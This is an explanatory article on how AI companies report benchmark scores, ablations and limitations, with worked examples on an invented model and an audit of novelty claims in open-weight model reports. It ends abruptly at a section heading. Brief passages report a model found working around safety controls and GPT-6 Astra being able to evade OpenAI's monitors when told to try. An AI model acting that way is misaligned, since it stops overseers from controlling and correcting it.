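# Rigor and disclosed limitations in AI companies' research reporting: ablations, benchmark scores and independent checks

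## What do AI companies publish about their models, and why does it need checking?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks using other programs. Companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI release new models every few months, along with documents on how well each model performs and what risks it carries. Many of these documents look like scientific papers, with tables, footnotes, appendices and sometimes a list of authors. But the company that sells the model usually wrote the document, ran most of the tests in it and decided which results to include.

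*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports that people use these results in deployment decisions, regulatory assessments and scientific claims, among other things. It found the results scattered across leaderboards, company blogs and several kinds of paper, in inconsistent formats. Companies publish most of their own material in four kinds of document: launch posts, release reports, model reports and sometimes separate methodology notes.

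### The launch post and its table of scores

The launch post is the web page that announces the model. The company's own staff write it to tell customers what the model can do and persuade them to use it, and nobody outside the company has to approve it. Its main feature is usually a table comparing the model's test scores with those of rival models. Google DeepMind's page for its Gemini 4 models has seventeen rows of scores, followed by twelve customer testimonials, all favorable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for the model of that name, has forty rows of scores.

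An invented row is easier to take apart than a real one. Suppose a company launches a model called Heron 2 and prints this:

| Benchmark | Heron 2 | Heron 1 | Osprey | Plover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LedgerFix | 71% | 63% | 66% | – |

The text beside the table credits the gain over Heron 1 to a new "memory layer".

LedgerFix is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Suppose it contains 400 broken accounting programs, and a model earns a point for each one that runs correctly after the model repairs it. The company compares its new result with those of the older Heron 1 and the two rivals, Osprey and Plover. These are called comparators, and a group of human experts can serve as one too. The 71% is a self-reported score because Heron's developer measured and published it. An independent evaluation is one that an outside body runs, scores and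 reports. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which published *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, does this for many models under identical conditions, and the research organization Epoch AI has compared its own reruns with developers' published figures.

The harness is the software around the model during a test: the prompts, tools, budget, number of retries and scoring. A model with a code editor and five attempts will probably repair more programs than the same model with one attempt and no editor, and a reader can't tell from the row which setup Heron 2 had. The effect may be large. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific work at a computer's command line, in OpenAI's published table. It scores 43.3% in Google DeepMind's table, where the label "AA" presumably means that Artificial Analysis ran the test. Both tables give the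 same model and benchmark names. Chance may account for some of the nine-point difference, but most likely the testing differed as well.

Heron's developer may have copied Osprey's 66% from Osprey's maker, in which case the row compares two harnesses as well as two models. Or it may have tested Osprey itself, in a harness that its engineers built around Heron. Neither method gives a clean comparison, and companies differ in which they use. Google takes rivals' scores from their makers' publications unless it marks an exception, according to *Model Evaluation* (2026), its methodology note for Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, Meta generally gave each rival the more favorable of its self-reported score and Meta's own rerun. For coding and tool-use tasks, Meta tested a rival itself only where no self-reported score existed, and it concedes that its setup may not show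 those models at their best.

The dash under Plover could mean, for example, that nobody ran the test, that the model refused it, or that the result was awkward for Heron. In OpenAI's table, thirteen of the forty rows have no score for any rival, and eight are labelled "internal", so outsiders may be unable to fill the gaps. There can be a good reason for a blank. Google notes that the longest version of one long-document test does not fit into other companies' models. Meta left out a result for xAI's Grok 4.2 on a test of locating items on a screen because it suspected that the model was giving positions in a different format and that a low score would be unfair. Without such a note, a reader cannot tell whether a company had a good reason for leaving a score out or omitted it because it was inconvenient.

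Heron 2 probably differs from Heron 1 in its size, training data and length of training, as well as in its memory layer. Türkoğlu (2026) makes the general point in *The novelty exposed* that a comparison between complete systems shows which one did better under the stated conditions, but shows little about any one condition when several change together. To credit the memory layer, the developer needs an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system (or one testing condition) to measure what that part contributes. Here, the developer would train a second Heron 2 without the layer and keep everything else the same.

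The row also lacks an error margin and a statement of limitations. Without an error margin, readers can't judge whether the five-point lead over Osprey is partly luck. Limitations are weaknesses in a study's design or conduct that could affect its findings or the claims people draw from them. For example, if all 400 programs are short and in one programming language, the 71% may be a poor guide to how the model would perform on a bank's software.

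### The reports behind the launch post

Some models come with a release report, a technical paper written by the company's researchers. It can go online without peer review, though a journal may publish a version later. Türkoğlu observes that such a report describes a system, gives results, explains the training and names the choices its authors regard as new. That mixture makes it hard to read as an experiment. A report can describe a model well and still contain no test of a particular component, such as the memory layer.

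Companies don't publish a technical report for every model. Stanford HAI reported in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* that Meta issued none for its flagship model Llama 4, and that Google released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked about the company's public commitments.

A model report, which companies call a model card or system card, describes a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers topics from biological weapons to coding scores. (The two are the same model, with stricter and looser safeguards.) Anthropic publishes a card with each release to explain its deployment decisions and to update a broader risk report on all its models. OpenAI's description of its system cards, quoted by Tom's Guide in *OpenAI just published a new safety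 report on AI development*, is similar but narrower. It says the cards "describe safety metrics at launch" and that the company uses the test results as one part of its decisions about safety and deployment. Legal duties also play a role. Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules its compliance framework addresses.

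In-house teams write these reports. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, lists the company's safety and security teams as its authors. Outsiders also take part in the testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself and brought in external evaluators for others, whose findings inform its launch decisions. Testing a model is different from reviewing the report on it, however, and corrections tend to come from the company. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) publicly corrected its card for two earlier models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card had described a grading change on one benchmark that was not yet in place for the runs behind the published scores. An outside reviewer would probably have missed the error, because finding it required the records of those runs.

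The methodology note is the shortest of the four and often the most useful to a skeptical reader. It explains how the company produced the numbers in the launch table, and the company's evaluation staff presumably write it, again with no outside reviewer. Google states in its note that it averaged its scores on one coding benchmark over five runs, using an internal version of its own harness. Meta discloses in its note that its staff repaired the tests for five faulty problems in another coding benchmark. For its next model, Meta put this material in the model report itself, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which has appendices on harness settings and on confidence intervals.

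### Why checking is needed

Checking would matter even if every number in these documents were honest. Heron's developer picks LedgerFix from dozens of possible benchmarks, builds the harness, runs the test, perhaps several times with different settings, and then decides whether to include the result in the table. Reasonable people could choose differently at each step, and the developer gains customers and investors if the score is high. OpenAI, for example, states under its table that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is the setting for how much computation a model spends on an answer. That choice is defensible and openly disclosed, but a customer using a cheaper setting should expect worse results.

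*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have incentives to present their systems favorably and may disclose selectively in model reports. It proposes third-party audits as one complement to these reports. Dartmouth's *AI Model Benchmark Comparison*, written for users of the college's chat service, says that each provider chooses what to release and which benchmarks to run, and that independent groups cannot keep up with new models.

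Reuel and colleagues collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. A reader who doubts a score will therefore rarely find a second one to compare it with. The one party is sometimes an outside tester, so the figure does not show how many scores companies reported for their own models.

Readers often cannot reproduce a company's results themselves. Many companies keep their models' weights private (the weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model), and they disclose little about the training data. Anthropic describes the training data of its September 2026 models as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and machine-made text. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers' disclosures each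 year, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some of that fall may be due to the index team changing its questions that year and making several of them harder. IBM scored 95 on the same questions, so a commercial developer can evidently answer most of them.

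Outside testers cannot always fully evaluate a model, even one on public sale. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that several independent organizations could not get a full set of scores for Claude Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic has a serious reason for such safeguards, since it wants to keep its models from helping with biological weapons and attacks on computer systems.

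### What speaks for the companies

A model's developer can test it more thoroughly than anyone else can. Anthropic examined several snapshots of its model from different points in training, including a version without the usual safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who got around them. Anthropic also monitored the model's work inside the company and, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, found the model working around safety controls. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have found this. Counting only independent results would exclude the best evidence on some questions.

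Companies also publish unfavorable results about their own models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Anthropic calls its own model a slight regression from Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior. Launch tables also include some tests on which rivals score higher. OpenAI's own table shows Claude Fable 5.1 beating Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Much of this material, especially the long lists of ordinary coding and math scores, seems to go beyond what any safety law requires. This openness is some evidence of good faith, but it is weaker evidence about what a company left out, since readers see only the bad news it chose to publish.

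Companies have decent reasons to withhold some information. A full training recipe would give competitors the result of very expensive work, and a detailed account of how a model helped to plan a biological attack could itself be dangerous. Secrecy can also improve a test, because if the questions leak into a model's training data (called contamination), a high score may reflect memory more than ability. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced an evaluation with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other partners in which both the model and the test questions stay confidential, and added that it does not rely on internal testing alone. The model in that trial comes from Google's small Flash Lite line, so the method is still unproven on a flagship model.

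### Six kinds of rigor

What would count as doing this well? Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, a position paper led from Microsoft Research for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argue that the AI field has too narrow an answer. It tends to equate rigor with correct methods: sound mathematics, large benchmarks, many competing systems, ablations, error bars. They call this methodological rigor and add five other kinds. For each kind they ask whether the researchers have made their choices explicit, and whether those choices are appropriate and well justified. Applied to the Heron row, the six come out roughly like this:

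| Kind of rigor | What it concerns | A question for Heron's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Background knowledge and assumptions | Does earlier work support the idea that repair tasks reveal programming skill? |
| Normative | Norms and values that shape the work | Why rank models by repairs and not by cost or safety? |
| Conceptual | The ideas under study | Does "repaired" mean free of the fault, or only that the program now runs? |
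| Methodological | The methods | Did Heron 2 and Osprey get the same tools and attempts? |
| Reporting | Which findings appear, and how | Is 71% the average run or the best one? |
| Interpretative | The conclusions drawn from the findings | Does 71% show that Heron 2 can look after a bank's software? |

The paper presents an argument rather than measurements, and it acknowledges that the kinds of rigor it describes overlap. Reporting and interpretative rigor matter most for company documents because outsiders often cannot repeat the method, but they can always read the report and check whether the conclusion follows from it.

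Rigorous reporting requires more than accuracy. Olteanu and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends products. Its results can be averaged over all ratings, over users or over products, and these averages can rank different systems first even though each is correct. Failures are also less likely to be published than successes. Olteanu and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what to report and breaking results down so that a good average cannot hide poor results in some cases.

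Interpretative rigor concerns whether a finding supports the claim drawn from it. A high score on a math benchmark might support the claim that a system solves textbook linear algebra problems accurately, or the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, but the second claim needs far more evidence. In its launch post, OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Astra leads on three of the six coding tests in the post's table, and Claude models lead narrowly on the other three. OpenAI openly reported all six results, but they support only the claim that Astra is best on three of the six tests.

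## What does a sound ablation look like?

In biology and medicine, ablation means removing tissue. Researchers have learned a good deal about the brain by destroying one small region in an animal and seeing which abilities it loses. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, borrowed the word in a 1974 tutorial on programs that understand speech. Engineers had designed each part of these programs for a known purpose, but they didn't know how much it contributed to the whole. They could measure that by removing it. The method works only if the program can run without the part, and many early AI programs couldn't. Researchers could then replace the part with a cruder one, for example a clever search strategy with one that tries everything.

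Thorough versions of the experiment soon followed. In *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, Paxton (1976) tested every combination of four design choices in a speech program, including whether to work through a sentence in order or outward from "islands" of words. Paxton ran each combination on 60 simulated utterances and analyzed how the choices, separately and together, affected accuracy, processing time and storage.

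Ablation was more than forty years old when Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that researchers too often skipped it. Researchers would propose several changes together, report one improved score, and leave readers to assume that every change was necessary. Sometimes a single change had produced the whole gain. Such a paper looks like more work than a paper with one idea, but it lacks the experiments that would show which idea mattered. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote the paper to start a debate, and they admitted to some of the bad habits it describes.

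### From a claim to a controlled comparison

The developer of Heron 2, the invented model introduced earlier, credits an eight-point gain on LedgerFix to a new memory layer. The developer might mean that the layer accounts for all eight points, or only that it helps a bit, and these claims need different evidence. A testable version would be: "In a model of this size, trained on this data, the layer adds at least two points on LedgerFix." In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering and computer science students, Krishnamachari (2026) advises researchers to commit to the hypothesis and one main measure before they run anything. Otherwise, a developer with a dozen benchmarks can pick the one where the layer happened to do well.

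Next, the developer has to decide whether to remove the layer or replace it. Removing it shows whether the layer is better than nothing, while replacing it shows whether this particular design is better than a simpler one. Krishnamachari considers replacement the most rigorous option when a natural simpler counterpart exists. A memory layer contains parameters (weights), so removing it also makes Heron smaller, and smaller models usually do worse whatever was cut. *NanoResearch* (2026) describes an automated research system whose instructions require a control version of matching size if removing a component substantially changes the model's capacity. For Heron, that would mean removing the layer and widening the rest of the network until the model has as many parameters as before.

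Everything else should stay equal. Both versions should learn from the same text, in the same order if possible, and from the same number of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). A with/without comparison that meets this standard is called controlled. If the new version also has better data or longer training, as Heron 2 probably does, the comparison is confounded. Sometimes the two versions can't be equal on every measure. Some designs contain many parameters but use only a few of them for each token, so a developer can match the total size or the amount of computation, but not both. The developer should then report both figures and state which one was equal.

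Tuning is easy to forget, but good settings can improve results more than a new component does. Every training run depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of the LSTM, a type of language model that dates from 1997. A series of papers had reported improvements from new and more complex designs. When Melis and colleagues tuned all the models properly, the plain LSTM performed best, and the earlier gains turned out to come from better settings.

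A company's ablation can go wrong in the same way. Its engineers have probably spent months finding settings that suit the full system. If they then remove the layer and keep those settings, the reduced version is slightly less well tuned, which makes the layer look better than it is. One remedy is to give both versions the same number of tuning attempts. This takes more work, and the company should at least report how much tuning each version got.

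### Could the difference be luck?

Two training runs of the same model don't give exactly the same result, because they start from different random weights and usually see the data in a different order. The developer should therefore train each version several times and compare the averages.

Suppose Heron's developer trains ten small models, five with the memory layer and five without, and gives them a repair test that is easy enough for small models:

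| Version | Average score | Standard deviation | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 74.0 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Without the layer | 73.2 | 0.9 | 5 |

The standard deviation is roughly how far a single run tends to fall from the average. The layer seems to add 0.8 points. To find the standard error of that difference, square each standard deviation, divide by the number of runs, add the two results and take the square root:

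√(0.8²/5 + 0.9²/5) = √(0.128 + 0.162) ≈ 0.54

With this few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either side of the difference, from about −0.4 to 2.0 points. The interval includes zero, so the developer has not established a gain. The layer may add two points, add nothing, or do slight harm.

The developer hasn't shown that the layer is useless either, since a gain of two points would be worth having. With this much noise, Krishnamachari's formula for how many runs an experiment needs gives about 18 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.8. The tutorial's practical minimum for experiments in general is ten runs per version, which is hard to meet when each run means training a language model. Published studies of model design often use only three or five.

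The runs have to be separate training runs. If the developer trains each version once and gives it the test five times, the results show how much the test score wobbles, but not how much luck there was in the training. Krishnamachari calls this mistake pseudoreplication and gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run and treats them as a million independent results. (A benchmark score has a chance error of its own, from the limited number of questions, even when there is only one model to test.)

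The developer should also report the parts that did not help. *Threshold-Based Selection for Continuous Optimization* (2026) describes a search method for finding the best solution to a mathematical problem. The method had four auxiliary parts, and the researchers tested all 16 combinations of them on 29 problems, 30 times each, for 13,920 runs. One part, called "drift", clearly made the results worse. Removing the auxiliary parts improved the method's average rank from 3.90 to 3.41, where 1 is best. If the paper had reported only the original version's score, anyone who copied the design would have copied a harmful part.

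Language models are far too expensive for 13,920 runs, but a company that tries six ideas and keeps two could at least name the four it dropped. Lipton and Steinhardt want reviewers to encourage this by preferring a paper with one simple idea that works and two negative results to a paper that gets the same gain from three ideas combined without ablations.

### Several parts at once

So far Heron has had one new part. Suppose it has two, the memory layer (A) and a new filter for the training data (B), and the developer has trained all four combinations often enough to ignore noise:

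| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 60 | 64 |
| **With A** | 65 | 66 |

The two parts together add 6 points, and how much of that gain is credited to the memory layer depends on the design of the ablation. In the simplest add-one-in design, the developer adds each part alone to the base model. A then gets 5 points and B gets 4, for a total of 9, which is more than the combined gain. In a leave-one-out design, the developer starts from the full system and removes one part at a time. The score falls from 66 to 64 without A and to 65 without B, so A gets 2 points and B gets 1, for a total of 3, only half the combined gain.

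Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the parts interact, and the size of the interaction is the full score, minus the score with each part alone, plus the base score:

66 − 65 − 64 + 60 = −3

*CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, uses the same formula for its components. A negative result can mean that the parts overlap. For example, the memory layer and the cleaner data may correct some of the same mistakes, leaving fewer for whichever is added second. It can also mean that the score is close to its maximum, since a model at 98% can't gain five points. A positive result means that the parts help each other. In the extreme case, neither has any effect alone, so a developer who added them one at a time to the base model would discard both.

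The Shapley value is a fair way to divide the six points between A and B. It averages what each component adds over both possible orders, and it comes from the theory of how partners should share what they earn together. If the developer adds A first, A gets 5 points and B gets 1. If the developer adds B first, B gets 4 and A gets 2. The averages are 3.5 for A and 2.5 for B, which add up to 6. But these averages don't describe a system anyone would build. A developer deciding whether to keep the memory layer in Heron 2 should look at the 2 points it adds to the full system, and someone who wants to put it into a plain model should look at the 5. The 3.5 is also not a property of the layer itself, because it would change if the layer were combined with a different component.

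Leave-one-out can fail badly when parts overlap completely. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team of AI agents where each has an identical clone. Removing any one agent changes nothing because its clone does the same job, so leave-one-out gives the agents no credit even if their work is essential. *ModelLens* (2026) reports a milder real case. Its system predicts which AI model will suit a task, using the model's name and a description of it. Each input was valuable alone but added much less when combined with the other, and leave-one-out obscured this overlap.

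The full factorial design, in which the developer tests every combination, avoids these problems and reveals the interactions. It also uses runs efficiently. With five runs for each of the four Herons, all twenty help to measure the average effect of the memory layer, since ten have it and ten don't. But the number of combinations doubles with every part, so five parts need 32 and ten need 1,024. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components in the software around an AI agent. It found so many awkward interactions that the obvious shortcut, adding whichever component looks best next, was unreliable.

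### Why companies test on small models

Training a leading model is too expensive for a company to repeat ten times to check one layer. The computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. If a full-size Heron cost $100 million to train, a version with a hundredth of the parameters and a hundredth of the data would cost about $10,000, and ten of them would cost $100,000. So it makes sense to run the ablation on small models, preferably at several sizes, and extrapolate to the full-size model if the gain holds steady as they grow.

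Extrapolating from small models to large ones can fail in several ways. A large model may learn on its own what the new part supplied to a small one, so the gain disappears. A design that trains smoothly at a small size may break down at a larger one. Interactions between parts can also change. In *More Is Not Always Better*, the interference between agent components reversed between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one. Some abilities can't be tested on small models. If a small Heron repairs none of the LedgerFix programs with or without the layer, the developer has to use an easier test or a stand-in measure and hope that the layer would affect LedgerFix scores in the same direction.

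The usual stand-in is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It takes little compute to measure and is much less noisy than a benchmark score, but two large studies of the Transformer found that it is a worse guide than many researchers had assumed.

### Do published improvements survive a fair test?

The Transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. Researchers have proposed many modifications to it, usually with experiments showing a gain, but developers have adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), a team mostly at Google, tried to find out why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt more than 40 variants in one codebase and compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters. As far as possible, they kept either the size or the amount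 of computation equal, and with few exceptions they used the same training settings. They trained each variant once in full and five times for an eighth of that length, to measure how much results varied between runs.

Most of the modifications did not meaningfully improve performance, and the noise was small enough to make this fairly clear. Across five short runs, the standard model's early loss averaged 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005. SwiGLU, a change to one mathematical function inside the network, lowered the loss to 2.127, a drop far too large to be luck. Another modification, transparent attention, had an early loss of 2.181, which is within the noise of the standard model's. But after full training it scored only 54 on a set of language-understanding tasks on which the standard model scored about 71, a gap that the early loss did not predict.

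Most of the changes that helped were small, made the model bigger or slower, or came from people working in the same code that Narang and colleagues used. The Switch Transformer belongs to more than one of these groups. It improved the results with roughly the same computation as the standard model, but it had 1.1 billion parameters, about five times as many. Whether that counts as a better design or just a bigger model depends on whether computation or model size matters more to the user.

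Narang and colleagues chose not to tune each modification separately, which may have put the modifications at a disadvantage. They checked this for one design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 configurations. Only two beat their first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182. This was one design out of dozens, so the check doesn't rule out the problem for the others. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code. Six replied, and all six confirmed that it was correct.

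Narang and colleagues concluded that modifications often fail to transfer from one implementation to another. They did not rerun the original experiments in the original code, so some of the published gains may have been real there and others may never have existed. Either way, an ablation in the company's own code can show that a layer helped Heron, but not that memory layers are a good idea in general. The study's first recommendation is to try a modification in several unrelated codebases.

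Models have grown a great deal since 2021. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the exercise with newer ideas. The Tencent team tested 19 modifications on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They trained each version on the same data in the same order, with the same settings, and the computation per step differed by no more than 0.13%. Their main measure was the average score on 12 benchmarks rather than the loss. Three training runs of the unmodified model averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so the team treated a change of less than about 0.5 points as indistinguishable from luck.

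Seven of the 19 modifications fell within the noise, six looked better and six looked worse. But a study that runs 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold has about a 62% chance of at least one false alarm, even if none of the modifications has any effect. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this with a stricter threshold, and only two improvements survived. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters, breaking down at nearly the same point in all three runs with different random starts. A company that had tested it only at the smaller size would have missed this failure, even with a statistically sound ablation.

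The other surviving modification, Softpick, gained 0.9 points. The team trained three Softpick models and found a probability of about 0.005 that luck alone would produce so large a difference. But they gave Softpick extra runs because it had performed best among modifications of its type, and correcting for 19 tests raises the probability to about 0.10. The gain is probably still real, since all three Softpick runs beat all three baseline runs.

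At 3 billion parameters, the seven promising modifications that finished training all stayed ahead of the standard model, but their order changed. Softpick fell from first place to sixth, and a combination that had been within the noise at the smaller size came first. Zhao and colleagues trained each of these larger models only once, so the new order may itself be mostly noise. Small runs seem to predict fairly well whether a change helps, but they seem to be poor at predicting how much it helps.

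In the same study, a modification called sigmoid attention had a loss only 2.4% above the standard model's, but its benchmark average was 16 points lower. An ablation that reported only the loss would have made the modification look nearly harmless.

The main weakness is again the shared settings, because designs that needed a different learning rate were not tested with one. The team's code also could not support the full original design of one modification, HyperConnections, so its poor result is weaker evidence. But the two studies tested different modifications at different sizes, five years apart, and in each, most of them failed. This record of published ideas is a reason to doubt a company's claim that a new architecture produced a gain if the company shows no ablation.

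### Changing the test and keeping the model

An ablation can also change the testing conditions while the model stays the same. This is much cheaper, because nobody has to train anything. Suppose Heron 1 got its 63% on LedgerFix in an old harness, and Heron 2 got its 71% in a new one with a code editor and more attempts. The developer can run the two missing combinations:

| | Old harness | New harness |
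|---|---|---|
| **Heron 1** | 63% | 69% |
| **Heron 2** | 65% | 71% |

Six of the eight points came from the harness, so customers with Heron 1 could get most of the improvement without buying the new model.

Testing a model with and without tools shows both what it can do unaided and what a customer with the same tools can expect. If a test's answers are online, turning off web search also shows how much of the score came from looking them up. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept a coding agent's model fixed and gave it four add-ons for setting up scientific simulations, such as a search tool for the manual and a check that stops the agent from finishing with an invalid file. On the harder tasks for one simulator, the similarity between the agent's files and correct ones rose from 0.720 to 0.789, and the variation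 between runs fell to about a sixteenth of what it had been. Because the model never changed, these improvements can be attributed to the add-ons. The final check helped most with a simulator for which the agent tended to leave out whole files, while search and stored notes helped with one for which it tended to choose wrong values.

Models should also be tested with their safeguards on and off, because a low score on a dangerous task can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it refused to answer. If Heron 2 scores 10% on a test of hazardous chemistry with its safeguards on and 60% with them off, the first score describes what an ordinary customer gets and the second what a criminal who got around the safeguards would get. A safety report should include both scores and explain what "off" means, since disabling a separate filter leaves the model unchanged, whereas retraining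 the model to stop refusing may also change its abilities. The same comparison on harmless tasks shows how often the safeguards block legitimate work.

The third condition is the reasoning budget, the amount of text a model may produce while working on a problem before it answers. A series of scores at different budgets is more useful here than a single on/off comparison. Heron 2 might score 71% with 50,000 tokens per problem and only 64% with the 10,000 that Heron 1 used. In that case most of the gain comes from longer reasoning, and customers pay for the extra tokens on every question. A series also shows whether extra budget has stopped helping. If the score is still climbing at the largest budget, the test has probably not reached the limit of what the model can do, which matters a great deal if the test is for a dangerous ability. Developers call the work of getting a model's best performance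 "elicitation", and ablations of tools, safeguards and budget can show how much of it went into a score.

### When a full-size ablation costs too much

Lipton and Steinhardt give a strong counterexample to their own advice. A 2012 paper on recognizing objects in photographs, from the ImageNet competition, set off the modern boom in neural networks. It combined several techniques without ablations, and researchers later found that some of the techniques were unnecessary. But the experiments were so expensive at the time, and the result so important, that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it. Lipton and Steinhardt also note that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that a careful study of a system's errors can teach as much.

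That is a good reason to publish a strong result early, but a weaker one for claiming to know which part produced it. A company that can't afford full-size ablations has cheaper ways to support such a claim, and the first is to publish its small-scale runs. It presumably has some, since engineers are unlikely to put an untested layer into a training run that costs many millions. The report should give the sizes tested and the gain at each one, so that readers can judge the extrapolation.

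Another way to save money is to test only some of the combinations. Four parts have 16 possible combinations, but a well-chosen eight will still include each part in half of the runs and give a good estimate of its average effect. However, some interactions become impossible to tell apart. *CONCORD-Rec* describes a different way to save: train all eight combinations of three parts with equal budgets, then add a fourth part only to the best and most informative of them.

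The easiest option is to label the claim as untested. Heron's developer could write: "Heron 2 scores eight points higher than Heron 1. We changed the size, the training data and the memory layer together, and we have not measured the layer's contribution at full size. In models a hundredth as large, the layer added 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.0." This takes three sentences and no computing time, and it reveals nothing about how the layer works.

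## Do companies test the features they present as new?

Companies mostly don't test these features, at least in the reports they publish with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Türkoğlu audited 40 such reports in November 2026 and found 73 claims that some part of a model's architecture or training was new. Only 19 of those claims came with a controlled comparison.

### How the audit worked

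The audit starts from Hugging Face's transformers library, a public collection of code for running language models. In mid-November, the library contained 171 architectures of the relevant type. The documentation for 80 of them linked to no paper, and the other 91 led to 82 different papers. Türkoğlu kept the 64 papers that named the model, dated from 2020 or later and covered more than a single component, then drew 40 at random, stratified by year. The sample included 14 of the 23 papers from 2024 and both papers from 2026.

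A statement counted as a novelty claim if it presented something as new in a report's abstract, introduction or list of contributions. Each claim got one of three grades: controlled comparison (model size, data and number of tokens held equal), confounded comparison, or no comparison.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each coded all 40 reports separately, following a protocol that Türkoğlu had written before coding began. They had to supply a word-for-word quote and a page number for every entry, and a script searched the report for the quote. If the script couldn't find it, the claim was dropped or given the lowest grade.

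Both models listed 51 of the same claims, and another 53 appeared on only one model's list. Their grades matched on 78% of the shared claims, for a kappa of 0.67 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A third model, xAI's Grok 4.7, settled the disagreements and decided which of the unshared claims to keep.

### What the audit found

Twelve of the 40 reports claimed nothing new in architecture or training. The other 28 made 73 claims of novelty, of which 19 (26%) had a controlled comparison, 20 (27%) had a confounded one and 34 (47%) had none. Eleven of the 28 reports (39%) had a controlled comparison for at least one claim, and 4 (14%) had one for every claim.

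One of those four was the report for OLMoE, from a team led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks called experts and uses only a few for each token. The team claimed that many small experts work better than a few large ones. To test this, they varied the number of experts and resized each one to keep the total and active parameter counts the same. They also tested "shared" experts, which process every token, and reported that these did not help.

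The audit doesn't separate companies from other developers, but its list of reports allows a rough split. Universities, nonprofits and public institutes led seven of the 28 reports with claims, and 10 of their 19 claims had a controlled comparison. For companies, including a few mixed teams, 9 of 54 claims did, or 17%. Seven reports are too few for a firm conclusion, and OLMoE alone accounts for four of the 10 claims with a controlled comparison, but the overall figure of 26% probably overstates the share for companies.

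There is no clear trend over time:

| Year of report | Claims with a controlled comparison | Reports with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 6 |
| 2023 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| 2024 | 11 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| 2025 | 3 of 27 | 3 of 8 |
| 2026 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

The share of claims with a controlled test fell from 39% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, partly because of one report, on Meituan's LongCat-Flash. It made nine of the 27 claims in 2025, and none of the nine was controlled. Six did have a confounded comparison, and the report gave both its token count and its computation, which most don't. Without LongCat-Flash, the 2025 share would be 3 of 18, or 17%. That is still lower than in 2024, but the difference could easily be chance, because there are few claims and they are clustered in few reports. The share of reports with at least one controlled test fell less, from 5 of 10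 to 3 of 8.

Only 4 of the 40 reports mentioned more than one training run or showed how much results varied between runs. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onward did, so their readers can't tell how much of a gain might be luck in training. Eight reports reran all their comparison models under one setup, while 22 copied at least some scores from elsewhere. Twenty-nine stated the number of training tokens and 12 stated the amount of computation, but only 2 described the data mixture well enough for someone else to rebuild it. Only the OLMoE report included all three.

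### How reliable is the count?

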